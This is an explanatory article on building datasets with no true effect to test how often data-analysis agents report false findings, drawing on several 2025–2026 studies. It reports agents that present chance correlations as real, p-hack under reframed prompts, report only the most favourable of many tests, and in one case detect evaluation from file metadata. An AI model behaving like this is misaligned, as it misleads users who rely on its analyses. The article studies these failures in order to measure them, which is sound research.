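# Building realistic datasets with no true effect to test data-analysis agents

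## What is a null dataset, and why must it look real?

A data-analysis agent is a language model that writes and runs code on a dataset and reports a conclusion. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can both do this. A user supplies a table and a question in plain English and gets back tests, graphs and a written summary. A null dataset is built so that the effect in question does not exist. Any such effect an agent reports is false, so researchers can use null datasets to measure how often an agent reports false findings.

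The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski describes a small trial of this kind in *The era of the statisticAIn?*. He simulated 100 people with five demographic characteristics and six behavioural indicators, all random noise, and asked Claude Code whether the data held any interesting patterns. The agent reported that people with more education did fewer leisure activities each month (a correlation of −0.23, p = 0.019). Kucharski then asked whether the analysis was robust, given how many comparisons the agent had made. The agent counted about 25 tests, raised the p-value to 0.475 to allow for them, and concluded that nothing in the dataset held up. In a fresh session with the same data, it reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men (p = 0.0001), and suggested that women might count more of what they do as leisure.

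### Outcome, predictor, covariate and p-value

Suppose a hospital has a table of 1,000 patients, one row each. Four invented rows show the layout:

| Age | Sex | Treatment | Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | F | drug | 148 |
| 34 | M | no drug | 121 |
| 66 | M | drug | 139 |
| 52 | F | no drug | 133 |

A doctor asks an agent whether a drug lowers blood pressure. Blood pressure is the outcome, the variable to be explained. Treatment is the predictor, the variable whose effect is in question. Age and sex are covariates, the other variables in the table. Age matters here because older patients tend to have higher blood pressure and doctors prescribe the drug to them more often. A plain comparison of treated and untreated patients would make a drug with no effect look harmful. Adjusting for age and sex means, in effect, comparing patients of the same age and sex.

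The null hypothesis is the assumption that the effect is zero, which here means that the drug makes no difference among patients of the same age and sex. Suppose the treated patients average 3 mmHg lower after adjustment. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. Analysts conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less. A significant result, or any other report of an effect, is a false positive when the effect does not exist.

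Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, make two points that bear on Kucharski's trial. The first is that a p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Kucharski built the null hypothesis into his data, and the p-value still came out at 0.019. The second is that a p-value rests on assumptions besides the null hypothesis, including that the analyst did not use intermediate results to decide which analysis to present. Claude Code ran about 25 tests and presented the most striking one, so its 0.019 did not mean what a p-value normally means.

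A null dataset has no effect in the process that produced its numbers, but almost any finite sample contains some association between any two columns. Kucharski's table did contain the correlation of −0.23, and the agent makes a mistake only when it presents such a chance association as a fact about people in general.

### How often chance produces a finding

When the null hypothesis is true and the other assumptions hold, a test at the 0.05 level gives a significant result 5% of the time. An analyst who runs one sound test on each of 20 null datasets should therefore expect one false positive, so a single false positive is weak evidence against an agent. It is more informative to compare the agent's false-positive rate, the share of null datasets on which it reports an effect, with the rate for a sound analysis of the same data. That second rate need not be exactly 5%. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating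 Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, simulated 110 series of monthly investment returns that none of the supplied variables could predict. A conventional regression test, set to 5% and corrected for the number of variables tried, gave a positive result in 8% of the series. Four agents that decided for themselves how much evidence was enough claimed to have a winning forecast in 16% to 44%.

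Running more tests makes a false positive more likely. *Multiple significance tests* (1995), a short note in the British Medical Journal, gives the arithmetic. One test of a true null hypothesis has a 0.95 chance of coming out non-significant, as it should. Two independent tests both do so with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90, and 20 tests with probability 0.95²⁰ = 0.36. The chance of at least one false positive among 20 is then

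1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64,

or 64%. For 25 independent tests, about as many as Claude Code counted, the same formula gives 72%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. This is where the agent's second answer came from: 25 × 0.019 = 0.475.

Real tests are seldom independent. Bland points out in *Multiple significance tests and the Bonferroni correction* that tests on the same set of people usually overlap, so the 64% is only a guide and the correction errs on the side of missing real differences. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this overlap matters in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*. They took records from real databases, assigned a "treatment" at random with no true effect, and had eleven language models analyse each experiment over ten rounds. The models saw the estimated effect after each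 round and chose which analysis to report. They reported false positives in 11.1% of experiments, against 7.5% for the first analysis, which each model had chosen before seeing any result. Ten independent tests would have produced at least one false positive about 40% of the time. But the ten rounds made the same comparison with different covariate adjustments, and the results of such analyses mostly agree.

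An agent can also go wrong without searching. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave Codex real datasets with every column shuffled independently, which breaks every association in the table. The agent still sometimes concluded that a strong relationship existed. In some of those runs, it had tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. In others, it had misunderstood statistical significance, which can happen even when an agent runs only one test.

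### Three requirements

A null dataset must meet three requirements to be of much use for testing an agent. The effect must certainly be absent, the data must have the structure of real data, and the agent must not be able to tell that the data were constructed.

Nobody can score an agent's answer without being certain of the true one. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other to find no such link. Both were told to use defensible methods, and both succeeded. The first reported a small association with p = 0.0006, and the second reported an estimate near zero with p = 0.855. Since nobody knows the true answer for that survey, nobody can mark either report as a false positive. Human researchers can also justify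 different analyses of the same data, which is why the project described in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) had at least five people independently reanalyse the data behind each of 100 published studies.

Even a simulated dataset needs checking for unintended effects. In Kucharski's second session, the reported difference between women and men had p = 0.0001. Eleven columns make 55 pairs, and 55 × 0.0001 is about 0.006, so testing every pair of noise columns should produce a p-value that small in fewer than one in a hundred datasets. The analysis also looked within age groups and occupations, so it made more than 55 comparisons. Still, a builder who saw that p-value would want to know whether it came from chance, a test unsuited to lopsided counts, or a link accidentally built into the simulation.

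Realistic structure matters because many analytical mistakes produce wrong answers only when the variables are related. In the hospital's table, an agent that forgets to adjust for age will get the drug's effect wrong. If age is unrelated to both treatment and blood pressure, the same omission does not bias the answer, and the agent's false-positive rate will be lower than it would be on the hospital's own records. Realistic structure also gives people subgroups in which to look for effects, and lets them use medical knowledge to explain what they find.

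The last requirement is to avoid giveaways, which are features of the data or the task that let an agent infer that the data are artificial or altered. An agent that realises this may guess that "no effect" is the expected answer, or take more care than it would in ordinary use. The literature calls a model's ability to tell a test from real use evaluation awareness. Giveaways can appear in file metadata as well as in the numbers. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tests agents on altered versions of gene-expression data, and during its development one agent worked out from a file name left in a compressed file's header that two items had been swapped. To fix this, the project passed every file, including the unaltered original, through the same program before an agent saw it.

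These requirements conflict, as the patient table shows. If a builder fills all four columns from a random number generator, the drug certainly has no effect. But 25-year-olds will have the same blood pressure on average as 85-year-olds, men the same as women, and the drug will go to the young as often as to the old. Anyone who plots blood pressure against age will see that the data didn't come from a hospital. If the builder instead uses the hospital's real records unchanged, the table will be convincing, but it can't be used for scoring because the drug may well work.

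In *Clinical Judgment and Statistics* (1980), Lee, McNeer and colleagues randomly divided the records of 1,073 heart patients at Duke University Medical Center into two groups, which they labelled as two "treatments". All the patients had received medical treatment rather than surgery. Their ages, diseased arteries and deaths were real, but the difference in treatment was invented. Overall five-year survival was similar in the two groups, at 69.3% and 72.0%. The researchers then looked at subgroups, as investigators often do when a trial is disappointing. Among 397 patients with three diseased vessels and an abnormally contracting heart, one "treatment" did significantly better than the other (p < 0.025). That difference faded when the researchers adjusted for several small imbalances in how ill the patients had been at the start.

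Among the 298 of those patients with no history of heart failure, the gap was larger, with 60% of one group and 80% of the other alive at three years. This gap remained after adjustment and even passed a Bonferroni threshold of about 0.003, set to allow for the 18 subgroups examined. According to the British Medical Journal note, someone could easily have explained the earlier subgroup result by saying that the better treatment helped the sickest patients most. Kucharski's agent also made up explanations for pure noise, so plausible column names may be enough to prompt them. But Lee and colleagues' patient data gave an analyst more ways to go wrong, including real differences in prognosis that could be mistaken for a treatment effect.

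*Phantom Evidence* (2026), an analysis of how generative AI produces false positives in science, states that a good negative control matches everything that could lead to the claim except the truth of the claim. Random assignment of the kind Lee and colleagues used comes close, but it also removes the pattern of who gets the drug. In the hospital's records the drug goes mostly to older patients, and reassigning it at random erases that pattern along with any effect, so the table looks like a clinical trial. Shuffling every column independently removes far more, including the link between age and blood pressure. Rewolinski and colleagues, who used that method, suggest null datasets with realistic covariate structure for future work.

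### Why null datasets are not enough

An agent that always answered "no effect" would have a false-positive rate of zero and pass any test made only of null datasets, but it would be useless as an analyst. The builder therefore also needs datasets with a planted effect, which is a real effect of known size added by the builder. The agent's sensitivity is the share of these datasets on which it reports the effect.

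Liu's results show how misleading the null datasets can be when used alone. In a second experiment, he added one sentence to the instructions of three of the agents, telling them to claim a winning forecast only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, after allowing for everything they had tried. He ran them on the null series and on 80 series with a weak but real predictor that explained 1% of the variation in returns.

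| Agent | False positives, original instructions | False positives, 5% rule | Real predictor detected, original instructions | Real predictor detected, 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

With the extra sentence, Sol almost stopped reporting anything, but only the other series reveal this. Judged on the null series alone, the sentence seems to solve the problem, and Sol seems to be the best of the three. Opus improved nearly as much and kept more than half of its detections.

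A test made only of null series can also hide differences between models. Under the original instructions, Opus and a smaller open model, Qwen3-32B, had false-positive rates of 34% and 35%. But Opus claimed a winning forecast far more often when a predictor was present, while Qwen3-32B's answers depended little on the data. It claimed a winning forecast for 40% of comparable null series and 44% of series with the strongest predictor.

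The size of the planted effect also matters. Any agent will detect that a drug lowers blood pressure by 40 mmHg, but this is little evidence that it could detect a drop of 4. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which describes a method for drawing hypotheses from nucleotide sequences, treats an empty result as informative only if the same analysis recovers a planted control effect of comparable size.

Kucharski's trial had no matching dataset with a real effect, so its most encouraging result is hard to interpret. Claude Code withdrew its finding as soon as he questioned it, and gave good statistical reasons. But it might have withdrawn a true finding just as readily, since a user who asks "are you sure?" is hinting at the answer he expects. Testing this would require asking the same question about a matching table in which education really did affect leisure.

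## Can a published study that found nothing serve as the test?

The easiest way to get realistic data is to reuse the public data from a published study that looked for an effect and did not find one. A tester can give those data to an agent, ask the original question and count any reported effect as a false positive. Because the records are real, they contain no signs of fabrication for the agent to detect. However, the scoring may be wrong, because failing to find an effect does not prove that there is none.

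Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (To p-hack is to keep trying analyses until one gives a significant p-value.) They gave the two agents data from four published political science papers with null or near-null results. Their eight prompts combined two ways of framing the research with four levels of pressure to produce a significant result. They did 640 runs, which comes to ten for each combination of paper, prompt and agent.

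According to the summary by Balani and Panda (2026) in *Reporting Under Pressure*, both agents gave stable estimates under ordinary prompts. When the prompt openly asked for significant results, they refused, calling the request scientific misconduct, and their estimates did not change. But when one prompt presented the search for significant results as a way of reporting uncertainty, both agents systematically tried different specifications (choices of variables, sample and statistical model) and reported inflated estimates. The inflation was greatest where the study's design left the analyst the most freedom. A randomised experiment usually leaves little, since a simple comparison of the groups answers the question. In an observational study, the analyst must also decide which covariates to adjust for and which cases to compare.

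The reframed prompt probably worked because it resembles the good practice of reporting how much an estimate varies across reasonable specifications. Reporting only the largest estimate is a mistake, so a scorer needs to check whether an agent gave the whole range or just one end of it.

The agents stayed steady under plain prompts, whereas in Kucharski's trial Claude Code presented noise as a finding without any pressure. But Kucharski asked for any interesting pattern, while Asher and colleagues asked for estimates of particular effects, which gives an agent less to search through.

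*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the truth from the integrity to report it under pressure. Asher and colleagues' results point to a failure of integrity, because the same agents handled the same data well until the wording changed.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes a similar failure on tasks whose right answer is certain. The data or code for some published results was unavailable, so the agent should have said so. Prompts that nudged the agents towards confirming a result cut Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks from 100% to 70%, and Codex's from 90% to 60%. Accuracy over all tasks rose slightly for Claude Code and by 12 percentage points for Codex, so the overall score would have hidden the problem. However, these tasks test whether an agent admits that it can't do an analysis, not whether it mistakes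 noise for an effect.

### P-Bench and its answer key

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu et al., 2026) introduces P-Bench, a much larger collection of 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine. Each task gives the agent a question, a dataset and a description of the variables. The agent chooses a method, computes a p-value and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. For some tasks the correct decision is "fail to reject", meaning the p-value is above 0.05 and the analysis doesn't give sufficient grounds for claiming an effect.

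The answer key comes from a reference analysis, a fixed and sound analysis of the same data. Miao and colleagues began with statistical claims in economics papers, biology papers and biostatistics course notes. They built an automated pipeline on Claude Code to rerun each analysis on a clean machine. For economics, it ran the original researchers' deposited scripts, and for biology, it rebuilt the analysis from the paper's methods section. The pipeline took each p-value from the run's log, not from the published text, and discarded claims it could not reproduce. Reviewers trained in statistics then checked every task.

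All 425 tasks start from real data, although Miao and colleagues deliberately added data-quality problems to some. They also simulated 8,642 tasks with null, borderline or medium effects and used them to train their own model, Fisher-R1. They could have scored these against the true effect, but the answer key is again the standard method's result on the simulated data. If the true effect is zero and that method gives p = 0.03, the "correct" answer is to reject the null hypothesis.

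P-Bench therefore measures whether an agent agrees with a competent analyst, which is useful but doesn't show how often the agent reports false effects. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, made the right decision in 92.9% of attempts at the easier tasks and 58.3% at the harder ones. These figures combine two kinds of mistake, claiming an effect that isn't in the answer key and missing one that is.

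Miao and colleagues do describe one mistake of the first kind. GPT-5.4 noticed a few extreme values in a cancer dataset but still ran an ordinary linear regression, and it reported a highly significant association between the number of mutations in a tumour and the tumour's purity. A test based on ranks, which extreme values affect much less, gave no significant association.

### What a null result leaves open

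One P-Bench task uses a randomised trial of therapy by phone for elderly people living alone in Tamil Nadu, India. The outcome is a depression score from 0 to 15. Three weeks after the therapy ended, its estimated effect relative to the control group was −0.0873 points, with p = 0.876. The task's answer key is "fail to reject".

Those two numbers are enough to work out roughly how much the trial leaves open. A two-sided p-value of 0.876 corresponds to an estimate 0.156 standard errors from zero. The standard error is therefore about 0.0873 / 0.156 = 0.56 points, and the 95% confidence interval is

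−0.0873 ± 1.96 × 0.56,

or about −1.2 to 1.0. The data are compatible with no effect, but also with therapy lowering the score by a whole point. An agent that announced a half-point benefit would be going beyond the evidence, yet nobody could say that the benefit was not there.

Equivalence testing, which Fitzgerald advocates in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, deals with part of this problem. The researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter and tests whether the true effect is smaller than that in either direction. In the usual version, a study passes at the 5% level if its 90% confidence interval lies inside the chosen limits. For the therapy trial, this interval runs from about −1.0 to 0.8, so the trial would pass with limits of ±1.5 points and fail with limits of ±0.5 points. If a tester accepted only published nulls that pass, an agent that claimed a large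 effect would almost certainly be wrong, but one that claimed a small effect might still be right.

Balani and Panda tested whether a language model can tell a convincing null result from an uninformative one. They wrote summaries of invented studies and gave the model different requests to interpret them. One summary described 120 observations and a difference whose confidence interval ran from −0.006 to 0.004, which is good evidence of little or no effect. Another described 24 observations and an interval from −0.171 to 0.024, which is too wide to show whether there is an effect. A third described a real effect. They collected 30 responses to each combination of summary and request, and used a separate prompt to have a language model judge how often the conclusion was wrong.

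| Study in the summary | Neutral request | Request for honesty | Request for the best positive case | Request for faults only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Convincing null | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Too small to tell | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

The 100% figure comes from asking the model for the best positive case about the small study. The model mostly declined to claim an effect, but it wrongly called the result a clean or credible null, when the study could not distinguish a true null from a missed effect. A tester who used that study as a published null would mark those answers correct. The 97% figure comes from a different mistake, in which a hostile request led the model to dismiss a real effect. Asher and colleagues could not have seen this mistake, because all four of their papers had null or near-null results.

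### Sound analysts disagree

Even a study with plenty of data may not have one right answer. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents three datasets, each with a hypothesis and a precise definition of the quantity to estimate. One came from a 2018 project in which 29 teams of researchers tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. If one of those nine teams had published alone, its data could have been used in a benchmark as a published null. The benchmark would then have counted an agent that reached the majority's conclusion as a false positive.

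The other two datasets came from a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers and a long-running survey of American voters. Bertran and colleagues ran agents based on four models from 2025, each with five personas, which are instructions that give the agent an attitude to the hypothesis. The most sceptical persona described the hypothesis as implausible, while the most confirmation-seeking one explicitly encouraged the agent to explore the data in the manner of p-hacking. The share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported differed between these two personas by 34 percentage points for the voter survey and 66 for the programming trial.

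Many of the runs behind such gaps were bad. A language-model auditor read the full transcripts of all 4,946 runs and passed 3,303. It rejected 57% of runs with the most confirmation-seeking persona, compared with 23% of runs with a neutral one. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the differences between personas but did not remove them. For the voter survey, estimates from runs that passed ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as how many covariates to include and whether to pool survey years.

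Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference, much smaller than telling it to look for support. An ordinary user's hopes may therefore matter less than an instruction to look for support. Still, if two analyses both pass an audit and disagree, a published null result gives the tester no independent way to decide between them, because it only shows which analysis the original researchers chose.

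The tester could reduce the disagreement by prescribing the analysis. Bertran and colleagues tried this with the referee data. They gave agents the documented method of one human team and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's estimate. But prescribing the method also removes most of the choices through which an agent might find a false effect, so the test becomes easier to score but less like the work it is meant to represent.

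P-Bench leaves the choice of method to the agent, so borderline results are awkward to score. One task asks whether CDK12 gene alterations are associated with survival among 419 men with prostate cancer. The reference analysis gives p = 0.054, so the correct decision is "fail to reject". An agent that made one different but reasonable choice and got p = 0.049 would receive no credit for its decision, although the evidence is almost the same. Miao and colleagues also report a stricter score that requires the agent's p-value to be close to the reference. This identifies cases where an agent reaches the right decision through a very different analysis, but it doesn't show which of two reasonable analyses is better.

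### Too few papers, and some that the agent has read

Published null results are also scarce. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to extract the findings of about 100,000 articles in more than 150 political science journals from 2010 to 2024. Fewer than 2% of the articles that relied on statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts. That would leave fewer than 2,000 candidates even if all 100,000 articles used statistics, and the tester would still have to discard those with no public data and those too small to be informative.

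P-Bench partly avoids this scarcity by collecting individual claims instead of whole papers. A paper that reports one significant result may also contain several non-significant ones, and each of those can become a task. But tests from one paper often share the same participants and flaws, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten separate studies. Running an agent many times on the same four papers, as Asher and colleagues did, shows how consistent it is on those papers but shows little about how it would perform on others.

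The paper may also have been in the agent's training data, so the agent could give the published answer without doing the analysis. In Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs, some agents recalled the referee study's findings instead of analysing the data. If the published result was null, recalling it would make an agent look more careful than it is.

### What published nulls can measure

Still, data from published null studies have missing values, odd codes, uneven groups and correlations that come from real data collection and are hard to reproduce. The question is realistic too, since researchers thought the effect likely enough to look for it. An agent that inspects the table for traces of a simulator will find none, unless the tester has added problems to the data, as Miao and colleagues did with some P-Bench datasets.

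Published studies that found no effect also suit comparisons that don't depend on the true effect. If an agent consistently estimates an effect of 0.1 under a plain prompt and 1.5 under pressure, on the same data over many runs, the wording changed the answer. Asher and colleagues' main result is a comparison of this kind, as is the gap between personas in Bertran and colleagues' study.

A false-positive rate does need it, so a builder who wants to measure one has to alter the data to remove the effect.

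## What does shuffling a dataset destroy, and what does it keep?

The simplest way to remove an effect from real data is to shuffle, or permute, the values in one or more columns of a table. The new order comes from a random number generator, so it can't depend on anything about the patients, and a shuffled column no longer has any real link to the columns beside it. The builder doesn't need a statistical model or a theory of how the data arose. How realistic the result looks depends on which columns the builder shuffles.

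### Shuffling every column

Here is the hospital's table with six invented patients and one extra column for the daily dose of the drug.

| Age | Sex | Treatment | Dose (mg) | Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | F | drug | 10 | 148 |
| 34 | M | no drug | 0 | 121 |
| 66 | M | drug | 5 | 139 |
| 52 | F | no drug | 0 | 133 |
| 28 | F | no drug | 0 | 116 |
| 79 | M | drug | 20 | 153 |

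Blood pressure rises with age, and the three treated patients are the three oldest. To shuffle column-wise, the builder puts the ages in a random order, then the sexes in another random order, and so on through the last column. One possible result is:

| Age | Sex | Treatment | Dose (mg) | Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | M | drug | 0 | 153 |
| 79 | F | drug | 5 | 116 |
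| 52 | M | no drug | 20 | 133 |
| 71 | F | no drug | 0 | 148 |
| 66 | M | drug | 10 | 121 |
| 34 | F | no drug | 0 | 139 |

Each column still holds the same six values, so its average, range, rounding and number of missing entries are unchanged. An agent that summarises one column at a time will get the same results as on the real table. But the rows no longer describe real people, because the shuffle has broken the relation between age and blood pressure, age and treatment, and every other pair of columns. It also changes the pattern of missing values, since a patient who skipped an appointment may lack several measurements at once, and the shuffle scatters those gaps over different rows.

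Some of the new rows are impossible. The first patient is listed as taking the drug at a dose of 0 mg, and the third is listed as untreated with a dose of 20 mg. In a table of 1,000 patients, half of them treated, about 500 rows will contain one of these contradictions.

The same problem arises in machine learning, where analysts shuffle one column to see how much a trained model relies on it. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeat two examples from earlier work: retired children, and people who graduated from high school before they were born. They warn that a model's predictions are unreliable for rows so unlike its training data. A data-analysis agent can also notice that the rows make no sense. It might then delete half the table, warn the user or conclude that someone has scrambled the data, and its answer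 would reveal little about how it treats ordinary records.

### How large the chance correlations are

In the shuffled table above, age and blood pressure have a correlation of −0.64, although nothing links them. Shuffling makes the correlation zero only on average. *Analytic Formulas for the Sample Moments of the Sample Correlation over Permutations* (Jaffrey and Dushkoff, 2020) shows that, across all possible shuffles of a table with n rows, the correlation averages 0 and its square averages exactly 1/(n − 1), whatever the distributions of the two columns.

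A short calculation gives the second result. Subtract each column's mean, so that the values xᵢ and yᵢ both sum to zero, and let y′ᵢ be the value that the shuffle puts in row i. With s for a column's standard deviation, the correlation is

r = Σ xᵢy′ᵢ / (n sₓ s_y).

We square the sum and average the result over all orders. The squared terms contribute n sₓ² s_y². The products of different rows contribute a little more, because two rows can't receive the same entry. When one row gets a high value, the values left for the others are slightly lower on average, so the average product of two shuffled values is −s_y²/(n − 1). This adds n sₓ² s_y²/(n − 1). The total is n² sₓ² s_y²/(n − 1), and dividing by (n sₓ s_y)² gives 1/(n − 1).

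The standard deviation of a chance correlation is therefore 1/√(n − 1). For six rows that is 0.45, so a correlation of −0.64 is unremarkable. It falls to 0.10 for 100 rows and 0.05 for 400. In a shuffled table of 400 patients, roughly one pair of columns in 20 will have a correlation beyond ±0.10. Kucharski's noise table had 100 rows, so its correlation of −0.23 between education and leisure was 2.3 standard deviations from zero. Among 55 pairs of columns, one correlation that large is expected by chance.

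### POPPER

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) made early use of column-wise shuffling. Its system, POPPER, tests hypotheses written in plain English, such as that a certain gene regulates an immune protein. One agent designs a statistical test relevant to the hypothesis, and a second writes the code and returns a p-value. POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, a non-negative score that averages at most 1 when there is no effect, and multiplies the scores as tests accumulate. It accepts the hypothesis when the product reaches 10. A non-negative quantity that averages at most 1 can reach 10 at most 10% of the time, so the intended false-positive rate is 10%.

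Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on DiscoveryBench, a collection of 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields, and on two sets of hypotheses about genes. They made negative examples by randomly shuffling the columns of the accompanying datasets. They compared POPPER with general-purpose agents that had no special statistical safeguards. All of them ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, except one that used OpenAI's o1. The table gives the results for DiscoveryBench and for the hypotheses about interleukin-2, an immune protein.

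| Method | False positives, DiscoveryBench | False positives, interleukin-2 | Real effects detected, DiscoveryBench | Real effects detected, interleukin-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen (writes code directly) | 14.5% | 2.0% | 37.8% | 14.0% |
| CodeGen with o1 | 24.8% | 1.3% | 41.9% | 25.0% |
| ReAct (alternates reasoning and code) | 7.8% | 0.0% | 38.3% | 1.0% |
| Self-Refine (revises after criticism) | 11.7% | 10.0% | 47.6% | 18.3% |
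| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 63.8% | 58.0% |

POPPER's false-positive rate of 10.3% is within run-to-run variation of the intended 10%. o1, the stronger reasoning model, produced more false positives on DiscoveryBench than Claude did with the same method. ReAct produced no false positives on the interleukin-2 negatives, but this means little because it also missed 99% of the real effects.

POPPER includes a checker that discards tests with too little bearing on the hypothesis. When Huang and colleagues removed it, false positives rose to 34% and 30% on the two gene collections, which they attribute to irrelevant tests. Shuffling may have contributed, because it creates a null dataset only for questions about relations between columns. It preserves the distribution of every column, so a test of one column by itself gives the same answer before and after. For example, shuffling gives "Does the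 drug lower blood pressure?" a known answer but doesn't change the answer to "Is the average blood pressure above 130?"

POPPER's design agent saw only the schema, meaning the names of rows and columns and any short descriptions, with no values or summary statistics. Huang et al. imposed this rule because the p-values would be invalid if the choice of test depended on the data. Later work with newer models supports the precaution. He et al. found that the extra false positives from searching the data largely disappeared when each model had to fix its next analysis before seeing the next batch of data. False-positive rates were then 5.4% to 7.9%, depending on the model.

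The rule also kept the design agent from seeing the impossible rows. The second agent opened the data only after the test was chosen. An ordinary agent reads the table before deciding what to do, so POPPER's false-positive rates don't show how such an agent would react to patients with contradictory records.

### Codex on eleven shuffled datasets

Rewolinski and colleagues gave a more recent agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, the whole table. They used eleven datasets from BLADE, a benchmark built from published studies revisited in textbooks or later analyses. Each dataset comes with a yes-or-no question. The agent analysed each dataset 100 times in its original form and 100 times with every column shuffled independently.

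In each set of 100 runs, the researchers tested five small changes, with 20 runs for each: adding irrelevant columns, altering the column names in one of two ways, and opening the question with a strong opinion that the answer was yes or that it was no. None of these should sway a competent analyst. On the original data, the changes explained less than 6% of the variation in the agent's answers to any one question, so even the leading opinions had little consistent influence.

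The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). Its instructions were to consider statistical significance and to answer no when there was no consistent evidence of a relationship. Rewolinski and colleagues then applied two checks.

The Yes check tests whether the agent's average answer on the original data is reliably above 50. It draws 10,000 random samples, with replacement, from the 100 answers and counts how many have an average of 50 or lower. The dataset passes if fewer than 5% of them do.

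The Overlap check compares the answers on original and shuffled data. It fits a smooth curve to each set, f_orig and f_null, and measures the area that lies under both:

OVL = ∫ min(f_orig(x), f_null(x)) dx, for x from 0 to 100.

The overlap is near 0 if the agent answers very differently when the data are noise, and near 1 if it answers the same way whether or not the data contain a signal. A dataset passes if the overlap is below 0.2.

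| Question | Average answer, shuffled | Average answer, original | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking instructors get higher ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.000 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.019 | Both |
| Do footballers with darker skin get more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.052 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.069 | Both |
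| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.102 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher perform better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.280 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location affect which capuchin monkeys win contests? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.540 | Neither |
| Do people take fewer precautions for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.549 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help dyslexic people read faster? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.681 | Neither |
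| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.746 | Neither |
| Does children's reliance on social cues vary with culture and age? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.842 | Neither |

On shuffled data, the average answer was always a no, between 7 and 32, so Codex mostly recognised noise. But some individual answers were strong yeses, especially for the questions about affairs and children's social cues, where the standard deviation was almost 20 points.

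The schools dataset is the only one on which the checks disagree. Rewolinski and colleagues warn that the positive conclusion may not be grounded in the data. But the agent's average on the shuffled version was only 17, so it didn't habitually answer yes when given noise. Its answers on the original data varied so much that many of the lower ones fell in the same range as its answers on the shuffled data. The results also depend on the thresholds, since the mortgage dataset passes both checks with an average barely above 50 and would have failed at an overlap threshold of 0.1.

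Most of the agent's yes answers on shuffled data came from misreading p-values or relying on the most favourable of several tests. In one shuffled version of the affairs data, 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of people with children had had an affair. The agent's two tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, but it concluded that having children was associated with fewer affairs and answered 80. In a shuffled version of the tooth data, none of the agent's three comparisons between humans and other primates was significant, and chimpanzees had lost more teeth than humans, but the agent answered 60.

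In the shuffled data on children's social cues, the agent answered 70 based on the most favourable of its tests. It found no effect of age, but the smallest p-value for a difference between sites was about 0.006. Its two models each had seven coefficients for the eight sites and one for age, or 16 in all. A Bonferroni correction for 16 tests raises 0.006 to about 0.10, so the difference would no longer have been significant. The question makes this mistake easy, because a difference on any one of several variables sounds like a partial yes.

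A second example is less clear-cut. In the shuffled chimpanzee data, one model suggested that males cracked nuts at half the rate of females (p = 0.012), while another found nothing. The agent answered 60. Multiplying the p-value by three to correct for the three predictors gives 0.036, so a careful analyst who used only the first model might have reported the same chance result. But the rates were meaningless, because the shuffle had paired the number of nuts cracked in one session with the length of another. The agent divided one by the other and didn't mention the mismatch in its explanation.

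Asking a model to check the work didn't help much. Rewolinski and colleagues had another agent review each analysis and predict how many of 100 similar analyses would give a more positive answer. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual results on the original data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

### Shuffling only the outcome

Rewolinski and colleagues leave realistic covariates to future work. The smallest step towards them is to shuffle only the outcome and keep every other column in place.

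| Age | Sex | Treatment | Dose (mg) | Blood pressure before | Blood pressure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | F | drug | 10 | 148 | 121 |
| 34 | M | no drug | 0 | 121 | 139 |
| 66 | M | drug | 5 | 139 | 116 |
| 52 | F | no drug | 0 | 133 | 153 |
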